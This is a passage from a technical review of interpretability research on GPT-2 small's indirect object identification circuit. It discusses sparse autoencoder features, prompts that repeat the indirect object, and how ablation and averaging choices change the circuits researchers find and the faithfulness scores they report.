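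### Repeated names before and after "and"

Kissane and colleagues used more prompts and tested the effect of removing features. They began with layer 5, which contains three of the circuit's four Induction Heads. At S2 they set one feature at a time to zero, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and measured the change in logit difference. Across 100 prompts, hundreds of features were active at this token at least once, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. A drop of 0.2 is about 6% of GPT-2 small's average of 3.56 on the 2022 prompts.

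Features 7515 and 27535 mattered most for BABA prompts, and the researchers interpreted both as marking a repeated token that came before "and" earlier in the prompt. Feature 44256 mattered most for ABBA prompts and seems to mark a repeated token that came after "and" earlier in the prompt. Path patching from individual features to the values of the S-Inhibition Heads identified the same three features, so these heads appear to use them. Removing features one at a time in layer 6 revealed two more for tokens that came before "and", one of them specific to names.

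All three layer 5 features come mainly from head 5.5, so a single head carries different signals in the two name orders. Its attention pattern doesn't show this difference, because in both orders the head attends from S2 to the token after S1.

### From the second "John" to the Name Mover

Kissane and colleagues studied how the later heads use these features by following one route, from layer 5 through S-Inhibition Head 8.6 to Name Mover Head 9.9. They calculated how each pair of features changes 9.9's attention score from END to the second name in the prompt. The second name is the subject in ABBA prompts and the indirect object in BABA prompts.

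In the BABA prompt "After John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "and" and writes features 7515 and 27535 at the second "John". Head 8.6 copies them to the final "to", where they enter the query of head 9.9. At "Mary", features 16927 and 4444 of the layer 9 residual stream seem to mark a name that follows "and". Together with the features in the query, they raise the attention score, so head 9.9 attends more to "Mary", the right answer.

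In the ABBA prompt "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", head 5.5 attends from the second "John" to "went" and writes features 44256 and 3047, which appear to have the same meaning. Head 8.6 again copies them to "to". The name after "and" is now the first "John", which has the same two features that "Mary" had in the other prompt. This time, pairing the features at "to" with those at "John" lowers the attention score, so head 9.9 attends less to "John", which leaves more attention for "Mary".

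The eight pairs formed by four query features and two key features explain 62% of the variance in the individual contributions over all 100 prompts. All the terms that involve a reconstruction error explain about 15%. The calculation covers only one route and one target, so it doesn't show how strongly the other S-Inhibition Heads depend on these features or how head 9.9 scores the first name.

On BABA prompts, head 8.6 partly promotes the indirect object, which doesn't match the name "S-Inhibition Head". Someone looking only at attention weights could easily miss this, because softmax makes the ratio of 9.9's attention to the two names equal to $e^{s_{IO} - s_S}$, where $s_{IO}$ and $s_S$ are their scores. Adding 1 to Mary's score changes this ratio as much as subtracting 1 from John's. The two changes differ only in how much attention the names get together, relative to other tokens.

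The sign change also explains why moving the S-Inhibition outputs between prompts with different name orders reversed the model's choice in the 2022 experiments. The signal from a BABA prompt promotes the name after "and", which is the subject in an ABBA prompt.

Kissane and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small uses a slightly different algorithm for each order. The model could instead use one procedure with a signed input, which raises the score of the name after "and" in BABA prompts and lowers it in ABBA prompts. An autoencoder would tend to represent such an input with separate features for the two signs, because feature strengths can't be negative. Different features in the two orders are therefore not enough to show that there are two mechanisms. A signed input also fits well with the 2023 finding that a single direction could reverse the model's preference.

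The two groups worked at the same time with separately trained autoencoders, and they agree that the model looks up the name after "and" on BABA prompts. They differ somewhat on ABBA prompts. In Ge and colleagues' account, the *Centered Entity* features attract attention to "Mary", while in Kissane and colleagues', the model avoids "John". Both effects could be present, since Kissane and colleagues calculated scores only for the second name.

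### Distance, rank or the word "and"

The longer-opening test in *Interpretability in the Wild* did not show whether the signal encodes the order of the names around "and" or the distance from S2 back to S1. Telling these apart requires an experiment that changes the distance but keeps the order.

Kissane and colleagues tested, without using any features, whether attention layers 5 and 6 pass on the distance to S1. They replaced these layers' outputs at S2 with outputs from prompts that had random names, extra text at the start, and more text between S1 and S2, but left the repeated name on the same side of "and". If the layers passed on the distance, the new outputs would have pointed the Name Movers to the wrong place. The model kept 93% of its logit difference, where 0% is the result of setting the two layers' outputs at S2 to zero.

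This is good evidence against an exact distance as the main signal from layers 5 and 6. A more direct test would match the distances and change the order. S1 is eight tokens before S2 in both "After Mary and John went to the big new store, John" and "After John and Mary went to the store, John". Exchanging the outputs at S2 between these two prompts should barely reduce the model's preference for the right name if the signal is a distance, but should greatly reduce it if the signal depends on the order around "and".

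The signal could also be the subject's rank among the names, first or second, with no role for "and" at all. To test this, Kissane and colleagues took the outputs of layers 5 and 6 from prompts in which only "and" was different, and patched them into the ordinary prompts at S2:

| Word in place of "and" | Logit difference kept |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| a comma | 35% |
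| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

On average the model kept 42%. Changing this one word did far more damage than changing the names and both distances together, so the signal isn't just a count of names.

The researchers hypothesized that the signal depends only on whether the name comes before or after "and". The evidence for this stronger claim is less convincing. A signal for the wrong order should push the result below 0%, but the result stayed well above 0% with all six replacements, so some useful information survives without "and". Most of the replacements also change the grammar. "Mary with John" and "Mary including John" no longer join the names as equals, whereas "Mary plus John" roughly does, and "plus" lowered the result least. GPT-2 small may be responding to the paired structure as well as to the word "and". A circuit traced in 2026 contains a broader signal of this kind,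 for the second item in a parallel pair.

The published averages also aren't broken down by name order or template, so they don't show whether "and" matters equally in both orders. Replacing it might do more damage in BABA prompts, where "and" is the token that head 5.5 reads. In ABBA prompts the head reads "went" instead, and information about "and" has to reach that token from two tokens back. The original fifteen templates could not have revealed the role of "and", because all of them join the names with it.

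### How reliable the features are

The autoencoders reproduce some layers much better than others. When Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's attention output with its reconstruction and discarded the error, the average logit difference hardly changed for layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably for layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose for layers 9 to 11, but the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary changed so much that the researchers took this as a sign of damage. The autoencoders were therefore unsuitable for studying the outputs of the S-Inhibition Heads and Name Movers, and the researchers could not trace a complete circuit of features. The calculation for heads 8.6 and 9.9 avoids part of this problem by using the heads' weights directly.

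Ge and colleagues traced features through every layer, but they discarded all reconstruction errors. Their autoencoder for attention layer 5 leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, and the transcoder for the MLP in layer 6 leaves 27%. The discarded errors could contain information that the circuit needs.

Feature descriptions based on reading examples can also be wrong. Kissane and colleagues describe feature 7803 in layer 3 as marking a repeated token that was previously *followed* by "and" or "or". In their printed examples, the earlier occurrence nearly always comes *after* one of these words, as in "and Tom" or "or tablet". On the IOI task, this mistake would assign the feature to the wrong name order. The examples also include "&", which also suggests that the model isn't relying on the literal word "and". The researchers say they examined the layer 5 features only briefly. The patching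 tests are stronger evidence because they don't depend on any feature's label.

A feature can matter to the model without giving researchers control over it. Makelov and colleagues tried to change the name order represented in the circuit's activations by exchanging features between prompts. This took up to six changes with autoencoders trained only on IOI prompts. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text often needed 32 or more, and did about as well as task-trained autoencoders whose feature directions stayed random throughout training. *SAGE* (2024) reported a similar test on the residual stream, where even 16 changes aimed at name order or the subject's name did not significantly alter the model's predictions. Edits using a supervised description built from labelled prompts succeeded over 90% of the time. These results don't contradict the removal experiments in layer 5, which tested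 a different location and measured only whether the model's preference weakens. But they suggest that a few features may leave out much of what the model represents about name order.

Information can also be present when an autoencoder has no feature for it. In the queries of head 10.0, Makelov and colleagues' autoencoders consistently learned features for the indirect object's name but few for the subject's name, although removing either kind of information changed the logit difference by about 0.5. They traced this to a small difference in size between the two kinds of information. An autoencoder could likewise fail to capture a weaker signal about distance or rank in layer 5 if the features for "and" were larger.

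*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* shows why removal tests are necessary. The feature most strongly associated with GPT-2 small's errors had a label that seemed to explain them, but setting it to zero didn't restore the right answers. Kissane and colleagues' three features passed this kind of test before anyone interpreted them.

It is unclear whether another autoencoder would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large autoencoder for the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features reappeared when the starting weights changed. Ge and colleagues used autoencoders with ReLU and a penalty on the sum of strengths, a design that found the same features more consistently than a newer type.

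Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that reappear across training runs account for most of the reconstruction and prediction. Unstable features each had little effect, but together they reflected a small set of dimensions that different training runs divided differently. On this evidence, features with a measurable effect on the IOI task are more likely than most to reappear. How the BABA signal is divided between features 7515 and 27535 may be less stable, and a new training run could merge the two or split them further even if GPT-2 small itself stayed the same.

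## Prompts that also repeat the indirect object, 2022–2026

In the original prompts only the subject's name repeats, so two different rules give the right answer. One is to output the name that occurs once, which is in effect the three-step algorithm from 2022. The other is to output the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, which is how *Interpretability in the Wild* explains the task in its introduction. The two rules give different results when the prompt mentions the indirect object a second time. In "Mary and John went to the store. Mary was tired. John gave a drink to", both names occur twice. The three-step algorithm removes both and has no name left to output, while the second rule still gives "Mary".

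When a prompt also repeats the indirect object, GPT-2 small still gives the right name a higher score than the other name on average, but the gap is smaller than usual. The size of the gap depends on how the prompt repeats the name. The gap is larger when the 2022 circuit runs on its own than in the full model.

### An extra sentence about one of the two people

Wang and colleagues built prompts meant to make the model fail. They added one of five short sentences about the indirect object, such as "Mary was tired" or "Mary enjoyed being with a friend", to their fifteen templates. An added sentence might disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the repeated name, so they also made a control set in which the same sentences were about the subject, John. In the control prompts, John's name appears three times and Mary's once.

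| Prompts | Logit difference | Probability of the IO name | Prompts where S scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.49 | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 0.59 | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 0.36 | 23.4% |

Repeating the indirect object's name cut the logit difference by 65%, and the model preferred the wrong name in nearly a quarter of the prompts. A control sentence that repeated the subject's name once more did not lower the logit difference, so the extra sentence alone can't explain the drop. The control raised the probability of the right name by 0.10. The subject's name started at a probability of only about 0.01, so most of that gain must have come from other words.

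Wang and colleagues expected the model to do worse on these prompts because the circuit relies on detecting repetition, and it did. But the model still preferred the right name in 76.6% of them. A model that followed the three-step algorithm literally would have no basis for choosing between the two names, so its average logit difference should be near zero. The researchers also concede that someone could have found such simple examples without knowing the circuit.

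A single published example shows the size of the effect. In the prompt, David and Elizabeth are working at a school, and Elizabeth decides to give a bone to somebody. Alexandre Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, reported that inserting "David had a good day" makes the wrong answer, "Elizabeth", more probable as the next word and "David" less probable. A reader who tried two versions got a probability of 2.6% for "Elizabeth" when the inserted sentence was about her and 8.1% when it was about David.

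### Two repetitions with opposite signals

The heads that detect repetition do so whether or not the repeated token is a subject. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most from a token to its earlier occurrence, and Induction Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five that attended most to the token after that earlier occurrence. Head 0.10 didn't attend to earlier occurrences in the random tokens, but in web text it attends to the earlier mention when a name repeats. These heads should therefore respond to a second "Mary" much as they respond to a second "John".

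The next stage of the circuit, the S-Inhibition Heads, then receives information about two repeated names. Wang and colleagues noticed that on the adversarial prompts these heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". They didn't analyse this further because neither their IOI prompts nor their reference prompts contain a repeated indirect object. They also say they don't understand the attention patterns of the S-Inhibition Heads.

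A head that reads from the second "Mary" would pass on the reverse of the normal token and position signals. In the six-set experiment, reversing both signals lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to -3.16. If the signals from the two names simply mix, a logit difference of 1.23 corresponds to about 65% of the signal coming from the second "John" and 35% from the second "Mary". This is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that the effects add in proportion and that the extra "Mary" has no other influence, but the Name Movers could also copy the name from there.

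The sparse features from 2024 lead to the same expectation. In Kissane and colleagues' account, some of these features make head 9.9 attend more to the name after "and". When Mary comes first in the opening pair, her second mention should activate these features and so increase attention to John. The second "John" should activate the features with the opposite effect. Kissane and colleagues ran their feature experiments only on prompts in which the subject alone repeats, so they did not test whether the two sets of features compete.

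### DoubleIO and TripleIO

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the 2022 circuit on two new sets of 200 prompts each. The indirect object's name appears twice in the DoubleIO prompts and three times in the TripleIO prompts. They compared the full model with the original circuit, mean-ablating everything outside the circuit. Faithfulness here is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, so a perfect match gives 1.

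| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model still prefers the correct name on average, even in TripleIO prompts, where that name occurs more often than the subject's. This rules out a rule that outputs the rarer name, since that would be the subject's. The model's preference weakens as the correct name is repeated more often.

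Repeating the indirect object weakens the model's preference for it but has little effect on the circuit's. The model's score falls from 3.56 on the original prompts to 2.12 with one extra mention and 1.23 with two, while the circuit's goes from about 3.10 to 2.72 to 3.17. The figures for the original prompts come from the 2022 study, which used a different set of prompts, so small differences mean little.

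A faithfulness of 2.586 is therefore a serious failure, even though the circuit does the task better than the model. The circuit is supposed to explain what GPT-2 small does, including its difficulty with these prompts. A similar mismatch exists on ordinary IOI prompts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that under mean ablation the 2022 circuit repeats only 15.2% of the model's wrong choices.

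### How the circuit outperforms the model

Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to a mechanism they call *S2 Hacking*. It arises because the 2022 circuit includes each head only at particular tokens. Duplicate Token Head 3.0, for example, belongs to the circuit only at the second mention of the subject (S2). At every other token, mean ablation replaces its output with an average.

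In the sentence about Mary, John and the store, this has the following consequences:

1. In the full model, the early heads operate at both the second "Mary" and the second "John", and can record at each that the name has occurred before.
2. The S-Inhibition Heads can read from both places. What they bring from the second "Mary" works against the right answer.
3. When the circuit runs alone, averages replace the outputs of the early heads at the second "Mary". The paths that would carry information about her repetition are cut.
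4. The early heads still operate normally at the second "John". Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 5.9, together with S-Inhibition Head 8.6, now favour the subject.
5. The Name Movers receive a signal to avoid John with little to oppose it, so they attend to Mary and copy her name.

The circuit gets the right answer because the ablation has removed the competing repetition. Whoever defined the circuit on ordinary prompts kept the heads at S2 and not at the other name, and so had in effect already decided which repetition counts.

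This explanation accounts well for the circuit's high scores, but it doesn't explain why the full model usually succeeds. In the full model, no ablation removes the effect of the second "Mary". To prefer the right name, the model must be influenced more by the second "John" than by the second "Mary", or other components must make up the difference. GPT-2 small might give priority to the more recent repetition, or to the subject of the current clause. In the 2022 adversarial prompts, the second "John" is both. Reversing the order of the two repetitions could separate recency from grammatical role, provided the last clause still identifies John as the giver.

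### The same heads with ten or twenty more edges

Since the original circuit misrepresents the model on these prompts, Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits. Both new circuits reuse all 26 heads of the original but add edges, the connections through which one component affects another. The original circuit has 110 edges in their count, to which the DoubleIO circuit adds 10 and the TripleIO circuit adds 20. The added edges are extra inputs to heads already in the circuit, as one would expect if those heads have to process another repeated name.

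The new circuits have a faithfulness of about 0.77 for DoubleIO and 0.79 for TripleIO, though the paper's table gives 0.778 for the latter. Converting these ratios back into logit differences makes the improvement easier to judge:

| Prompts | Original circuit minus model | New circuit minus model |
|---|---|---|
| DoubleIO | +0.60 | about -0.49 |
| TripleIO | +1.95 | about -0.26 |

For TripleIO, the 20 extra connections bring the new circuit much closer to the model. For DoubleIO, the old circuit favors the right name by 0.60 more than the model does, and the new one favors it by nearly 0.60 less. Both new circuits also fall further short of the model than the original circuit does on its own prompts, where it reaches 87% of the model's score. These results suggest that the added connections matter, but that the circuits still lack part of what the model does.

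Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, but that conclusion combines a positive and a negative result. The heads found in 2022 remain useful on prompts that the original algorithm doesn't cover. However, the 2022 circuit, meaning those heads with their original connections, does not describe the model on those prompts. The first result matters more for deciding which parts of GPT-2 small to examine, and the second for predicting its answers.

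The first result is also limited because the search for each new circuit started from the original circuit, which favours keeping that circuit's heads. An independent search might have selected most of the same heads, but it might also have found that some contribute nothing on DoubleIO prompts or that heads outside the original 26 work better.

Even a complete overlap wouldn't show that the heads carry out the same procedure. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us* (2026) reports that circuits made of whole components overlap between tasks as unrelated as addition and multiple-choice science questions, while circuits made of individual neurons were specific to their tasks. The paper also cites a 2024 result that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium, a larger model, shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. If a head can serve several tasks, its presence in two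 circuits is weak evidence for a common algorithm. Within IOI, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) found that changing the template can change how a component does its job, even when the component stays in use.

The most likely explanation for the results with repeated indirect objects is that the individual heads still detect repetition, pass on its position and copy a name, but now have two repetitions to process. The result would then depend on how much weight the later heads give each one. The three-step algorithm leaves out this weighting because the original prompts repeat only the subject.

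### Name order and head 2.2

Name order still matters when both names repeat. Nainani and colleagues found better performance when the indirect object's name comes first in the opening pair, as in ABBA prompts. They also report evidence that Previous Token Head 2.2 favours the first name, but the paper's main text and appendix are inconsistent about this head, so this evidence is a weak basis for explaining the order effect.

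The direction of the effect is also hard to explain from the head's known role. Head 2.2 only supplies the Induction Heads with a record of the previous token. If it recorded the first name more strongly, later heads should detect that name's repetition more easily, and the Name Movers should attend to it less. In an ABBA prompt with a repeated indirect object, the first name is the right answer, so a stronger record of it should hurt performance, but the observed effect is the opposite. Head 2.2 might favour the first name in some other way, or different heads might produce the order effect and outweigh head 2.2's contribution.

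The 2022 knockouts limit how much head 2.2 could explain on ordinary prompts. Removing it alone lowers the circuit's logit difference from about 3.10 to 2.28, a clear effect but a smaller one than removing the other Previous Token Head, 4.11, which lowers it to 1.75. Testing whether 2.2 contributes to the order effect would require ablating it separately on ABBA and BABA prompts with a repeated indirect object and checking whether the gap between the two orders shrinks.

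Another possible source is the difference Kissane and colleagues found in how head 5.5 treats names before and after "and". When a prompt repeats both names, one comes before "and" and the other after it. If the head's signal is stronger for the repeated name after "and", the model would suppress the second name more strongly than the first. That would help in the ABBA order, where the subject comes second. No experiment has compared the strengths of the two signals on such prompts.

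### Whether the model is right 89% of the time

Nainani and colleagues also give a figure of 89% for the full model on DoubleIO prompts. It would be natural to read this as the share of prompts on which the model prefers the right name, but the same number follows directly from the average logit difference. With only two names to choose between, a logit difference $d$ gives the right name a probability of

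$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

For $d = 2.118$, this is 0.893. The paper's text has 2.138 where its table has 2.118, but both round to 89%.

A probability computed from an average logit difference doesn't give the model's accuracy, which is the share of prompts where the logit difference is above zero. If every prompt had a logit difference of exactly 2.118, the accuracy would be 100%. If the scores varied widely around the same average, some would fall below zero and the accuracy would be lower.

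The 2022 results allow a check, because Wang and colleagues report both the average and the share of right preferences:

| Prompts | Average logit difference | Probability from the formula | Measured share of right preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 97.2% | 99.3% |
| Extra sentence about S | 3.64 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Extra sentence about IO | 1.23 | 77.4% | 76.6% |

On the original prompts, the formula predicts four times as many errors as the model makes. Its prediction for the adversarial prompts is close to the measured error rate, but only because the scores on those prompts happen to vary by the right amount.

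The true accuracy on DoubleIO could still be near 89%. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the 2022 error rates imply standard deviations of about 1.4 for the original and control prompts and 1.7 for the adversarial ones. With an average score of 2.118, those standard deviations would give an accuracy between 89% and 93%. The reported figure is therefore plausible, but it may add no information beyond the logit difference.

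### Why one extra mention had different effects

Like the adversarial prompts from 2022, DoubleIO prompts add one mention of the indirect object, but the model averaged 1.23 on the 2022 prompts and 2.118 on DoubleIO in 2024. The 2022 figure is almost identical to the result for TripleIO, which adds two mentions.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 0.89 between the studies. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of about 1.7, the average should be accurate to about 0.12. However, this calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If many of them share a template and the effect depends on the template, the average is less accurate than this.

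Wording is a more plausible explanation. All five sentences inserted in 2022 have the indirect object as their subject and come shortly before the last clause. Mary, like John, is then both a repeated name and a recent subject. A mention of Mary in a different grammatical role, or earlier in the prompt, might interfere less with the effect of the second "John". The order effect could also contribute if the two studies used different proportions of ABBA and BABA prompts.

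Running the same name pairs through both studies' templates, with equal numbers of each name order, would show how much of the difference in results comes from the wording. Until then, knowing that a prompt mentions the indirect object one extra time is not enough to predict the model's score. An informal experiment from 2026 suggests that the extra mention can even leave the model's choice almost unchanged.

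### The indirect object's name as the name of a park

The experiment repeated the indirect object as part of a place name. The test prompts had the form "Later, John and Mary went to Mary Park. John gave a drink to", and the control prompts were identical except that "Cedar Park" replaced "Mary Park". Combining 8 templates with 16 pairs of names gave 128 matched pairs of prompts.

The second "Mary" lowered the logit difference by only 0.23 on average. The model preferred the right name in 95.4% of the control prompts and 94.5% of the test prompts, a difference of about one prompt in 128. The drop in logit difference was unlikely to be chance, with p-values of about 0.002 to 0.003 in several statistical tests. However, these tests treat all 128 pairs as independent, although the pairs share just eight templates. The effect also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 0.84 between pairs.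 If the changes follow a bell curve, the repeated name left the logit difference unchanged or raised it in about four pairs out of ten.

At the extra "Mary", the Duplicate Token Heads attended back to the first "Mary" with an average weight of 0.53 to 0.57. In the control prompts, where nothing is repeated at that position, the weight was at most 0.001. The heads therefore responded to the repeated "Mary" about as strongly as they do to a repeated subject. The S-Inhibition Heads still attended mostly to the second "John". One didn't shift at all, and two others shifted noticeably towards the extra "Mary" but still attended more to "John" on average.

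Together with the 2022 observations, this suggests that the decisive step comes after the model detects the repetition. On the 2022 adversarial prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", and the logit difference fell by 2.32, whereas with "Mary Park" they mostly did not attend to "Mary", and it fell by 0.23. The data support the experimenter's narrower conclusion that a response from the Duplicate Token Heads alone is not enough to suppress a name substantially.

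A small change in the final score doesn't prove that the suppression is small. The extra "Mary" may make some heads suppress her name while giving the Name Movers another place to copy it from, and the two effects would partly cancel. The control also changes two things, because "Cedar" is neither a repeated word nor a person's name. A third version with an unused first name, such as "Susan Park", would separate the effect of repetition from that of having any first name there.

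The Name Mover Heads still attended mostly to the indirect object's original mention, whereas the Negative Name Mover Heads shifted much more towards the extra one. The experimenter had no explanation for this. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It found that negative head 10.7 lowers the score of a word when earlier layers already predict that word and it has appeared in the prompt. An extra "Mary" gives such a head a second occurrence of the predicted word to attend to. This would explain why the head's attention moves, but not why the attention of the positive heads, which also attend to names, moves so much less.

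The experimenter was cautious about all of these results and asked readers to correct any misunderstanding of the 2022 circuit. The experiment recorded attention and final scores but included no patching, so it can't establish which heads caused the drop. The experimenter planned to ablate components next to see what changes the S-Inhibition Heads' behaviour. A more direct test would run the model on "Mary Park" while holding those heads' attention at its values from "Cedar Park". If the drop of 0.23 disappeared, the shift in their attention would be its cause.

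## How the way of measuring changes the circuit found, 2024–2026

Evidence on whether the IOI circuit varies comes from comparing groups of prompts, such as ABBA with BABA, or ordinary prompts with prompts that repeat both names. If two groups yield different circuits, GPT-2 small may process them differently, but the extraction method may also have created the difference. In S2 Hacking, for example, the ablation removed the competing repetition. A method can also hide a real difference in the model.

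### How averages hide an effect

Automatic methods for finding circuits usually score each edge by how much the logit difference depends on it. They average these scores over many prompts and discard the edges whose average is close to zero. The table shows three invented edges, scored on a set with equal numbers of ABBA and BABA prompts.

| Invented edge | Effect on ABBA | Effect on BABA | Average | Kept at a threshold of 0.2 |
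|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +0.8 | -0.6 | +0.1 | no |
| Y | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | yes |
| Z | +0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | yes |

Edge X has the largest effect in both name orders, but the two effects nearly cancel, so the method drops it. A connection from a head that always favours the first name would behave this way, helping on ABBA prompts and hurting on BABA prompts. Edges Y and Z get the same score, although Z has no effect on BABA prompts.

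Averaging the absolute values would recover X, with a score of 0.7. But it still wouldn't separate Y from Z, and it would give a score of 0.3 to an edge whose effect flips at random between +0.3 and -0.3. A signed average for each name order avoids these problems, though it can still hide differences between templates. One method from 2026 goes further by tracing every prompt separately and grouping the results afterwards.

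Averaging by token position causes a related problem. In "After Mary and John went to the store", the second token is IO, while in "After John and Mary went to the store" it is S1. Averaging the activation at that position over both orders therefore mixes the two roles. The 2022 averages did not have this problem because their reference prompts contained three unrelated names, so no name had either role.

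Averaging scores by position has the same problem. Suppose an induction head reads from the token after S1, which is "went" in ABBA prompts and "and" in BABA prompts, and this connection has an effect of 0.3 in both orders. Averaged by position over the whole set, the connection would appear as two separate effects of 0.15, and a threshold of 0.2 would remove both.

### The same circuit under different ablations

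Researchers also have to choose how to disable everything outside a circuit. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested how much this matters by scoring the 2022 IOI circuit in several ways. The original method gave a faithfulness of 87%, while other combinations of choices gave scores above 100% or below 0% for the same circuit and model.

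| Change to the test | Effect on measured faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower, but not significantly so for edges |
| Ignore the token positions that the circuit specifies | lower |
| Average over a larger reference set | higher |
| Average each prompt's percentage instead of dividing the two averages | much higher |

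When researchers ablate whole heads, each head in the circuit still sends its output to every later head in the circuit, even through connections that the published description omits. Ablating edges cuts those connections too. This raised the score, so the omitted connections probably work against the right answer on balance. When edges were ablated and token positions were taken into account, the median score was well over 100%. Miller and colleagues find this worrying because that version of the test matches the 2022 hypothesis most closely.

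The last row of the table concerns only arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's average gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Dividing prompt by prompt gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The percentage for a prompt can be enormous when the model's logit difference is close to zero, which probably explains why some prompts in the study had scores of tens of thousands of percent.

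Even without those outliers, scores varied between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

They also found consistently higher faithfulness on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. The 26 heads may capture more of what GPT-2 small does on BABA prompts, but faithfulness also rises when only the full model does worse, as on the TripleIO prompts. For example, if the circuit's logit difference were 3.0 on both orders and the model's were 3.8 on ABBA and 3.2 on BABA, faithfulness would be 79% and 94%, respectively. Telling these explanations apart would require the circuit's and the model's logit differences for each order.

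### The replacement prompts define the task

The choice of ablation can also determine which edges belong in a circuit. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer that they compiled from a known program. One edge carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the edge seems unnecessary, but replacing it with zeros destroys the positional information and makes the edge seem essential. The researchers conclude that a set of prompts defines a best circuit only in combination with a specific ablation.

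On the IOI task, this matters most when researchers study the name orders separately. Three plausible sources of replacement activations for an ABBA prompt would test different things:

| Source of the replacement | Position signal | Identity of the repeated name | What the test can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABBA prompt with other names | unchanged | changed | edges that carry names |
| BABA prompt with the same subject | reversed | unchanged | edges that carry order |
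| Prompt with three unrelated names | removed | removed | edges that carry either |

A search that uses ABBA prompts for both its inputs and its replacements could miss the position signal, even though that signal has a larger effect than the token signal. If a second search used BABA prompts with unrelated names as replacements, the two searches would find different circuits even if the model treated both name orders alike.

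### Aligning prompts by role

Most automatic methods ignore token positions: if an edge is in the circuit, it is there at every token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, developed a method that scores an edge separately at each position. They started from edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing what component $u$ sends to component $v$:

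$$\text{effect} \approx (z_u^* - z_u)^\top \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ is the output of $u$ on the original prompt, $z_u^*$ is its output on the replacement prompt, and $\nabla_v M$ is the rate at which the logit difference $M$ changes with the input to $v$. With this estimate, researchers don't have to run the model again for every edge. But it covers only connections within one token position, even though attention heads move information between positions.

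To score a connection from token $j$ to token $i$ through an attention head, Haklay and colleagues do the following:

1. Run the model on the original and the replacement prompt and store the head's queries, keys and values.
2. Replace one item: the value at $j$, the key at $j$, or the query at $i$ where it meets the key at $j$.
3. Recompute the head's output at $i$, including the attention weights if the query or key has changed.
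4. Multiply the change in that output by the rate at which the logit difference depends on it.

Each head gets separate scores for what it copies from a token and for why it attends to that token. This produces an average of about 593,000 edges per ABBA prompt.

Scores from differently worded prompts need a common set of positions before researchers can average them. Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, always in the same order. Applied to two of the original templates, their hand-made labels for ABBA prompts would give:

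| Span | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | After | Friends |
| IO | Mary | Mary |
| and | and | and |
| S1 | John | John |
| S1+1 | went | found |
| First action | to the store, | a ring at the school. |
| S2 | John | John |
| Second action | gave a drink | gave it |
| to | to | to |

They add up the scores of all token-level edges that connect the same two spans and then average over prompts:

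$$g(e) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\;\sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

Here $e$ is an edge between spans, $f_x(e)$ contains the matching token-level edges in prompt $x$, and $N$ is the number of prompts. Both sums keep the signs, so an edge's effects can still cancel out if it helps in one template and hurts in another, or if it has opposite effects on two tokens inside a long span.

The method requires spans to come in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues made separate label sets and circuits for ABBA and BABA. They note that a single set could cover both orders only by putting the two names in one span, which would mix IO with S1.

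They also had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write and apply labels. One of its schemes put both names and the "and" between them into a span called "Primary Subjects". Another had separate spans called "First Person" and "Second Person", which label the names by their order in the sentence, so "First Person" would be IO in ABBA prompts and S1 in BABA prompts.

### What position-blind methods miss

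Haklay and colleagues measured how often effects at different positions cancel out in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They ranked the edges in two ways from the same scores. The first ranking summed absolute values over all positions. The second summed signed values over positions within each prompt and then took the absolute value, so opposite effects within a prompt could cancel. As a control, they applied a single ranking method to three subsets of the data.

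| Part of the ranking | Edges that differ between the two methods | Edges that differ between data subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 17.1% | 3.9% |
| Top 5% | 13.4% | 2.4% |
| Top 10% | 12.1% | 2.3% |

The choice of prompts alone doesn't explain the 17.1%, because changing the prompts in the control altered less than a quarter as many edges. The comparison concerns cancellation between positions within one prompt. It doesn't show how much cancels between ABBA and BABA prompts, as in the example of the invented edge X, because both rankings take absolute values before combining prompts.

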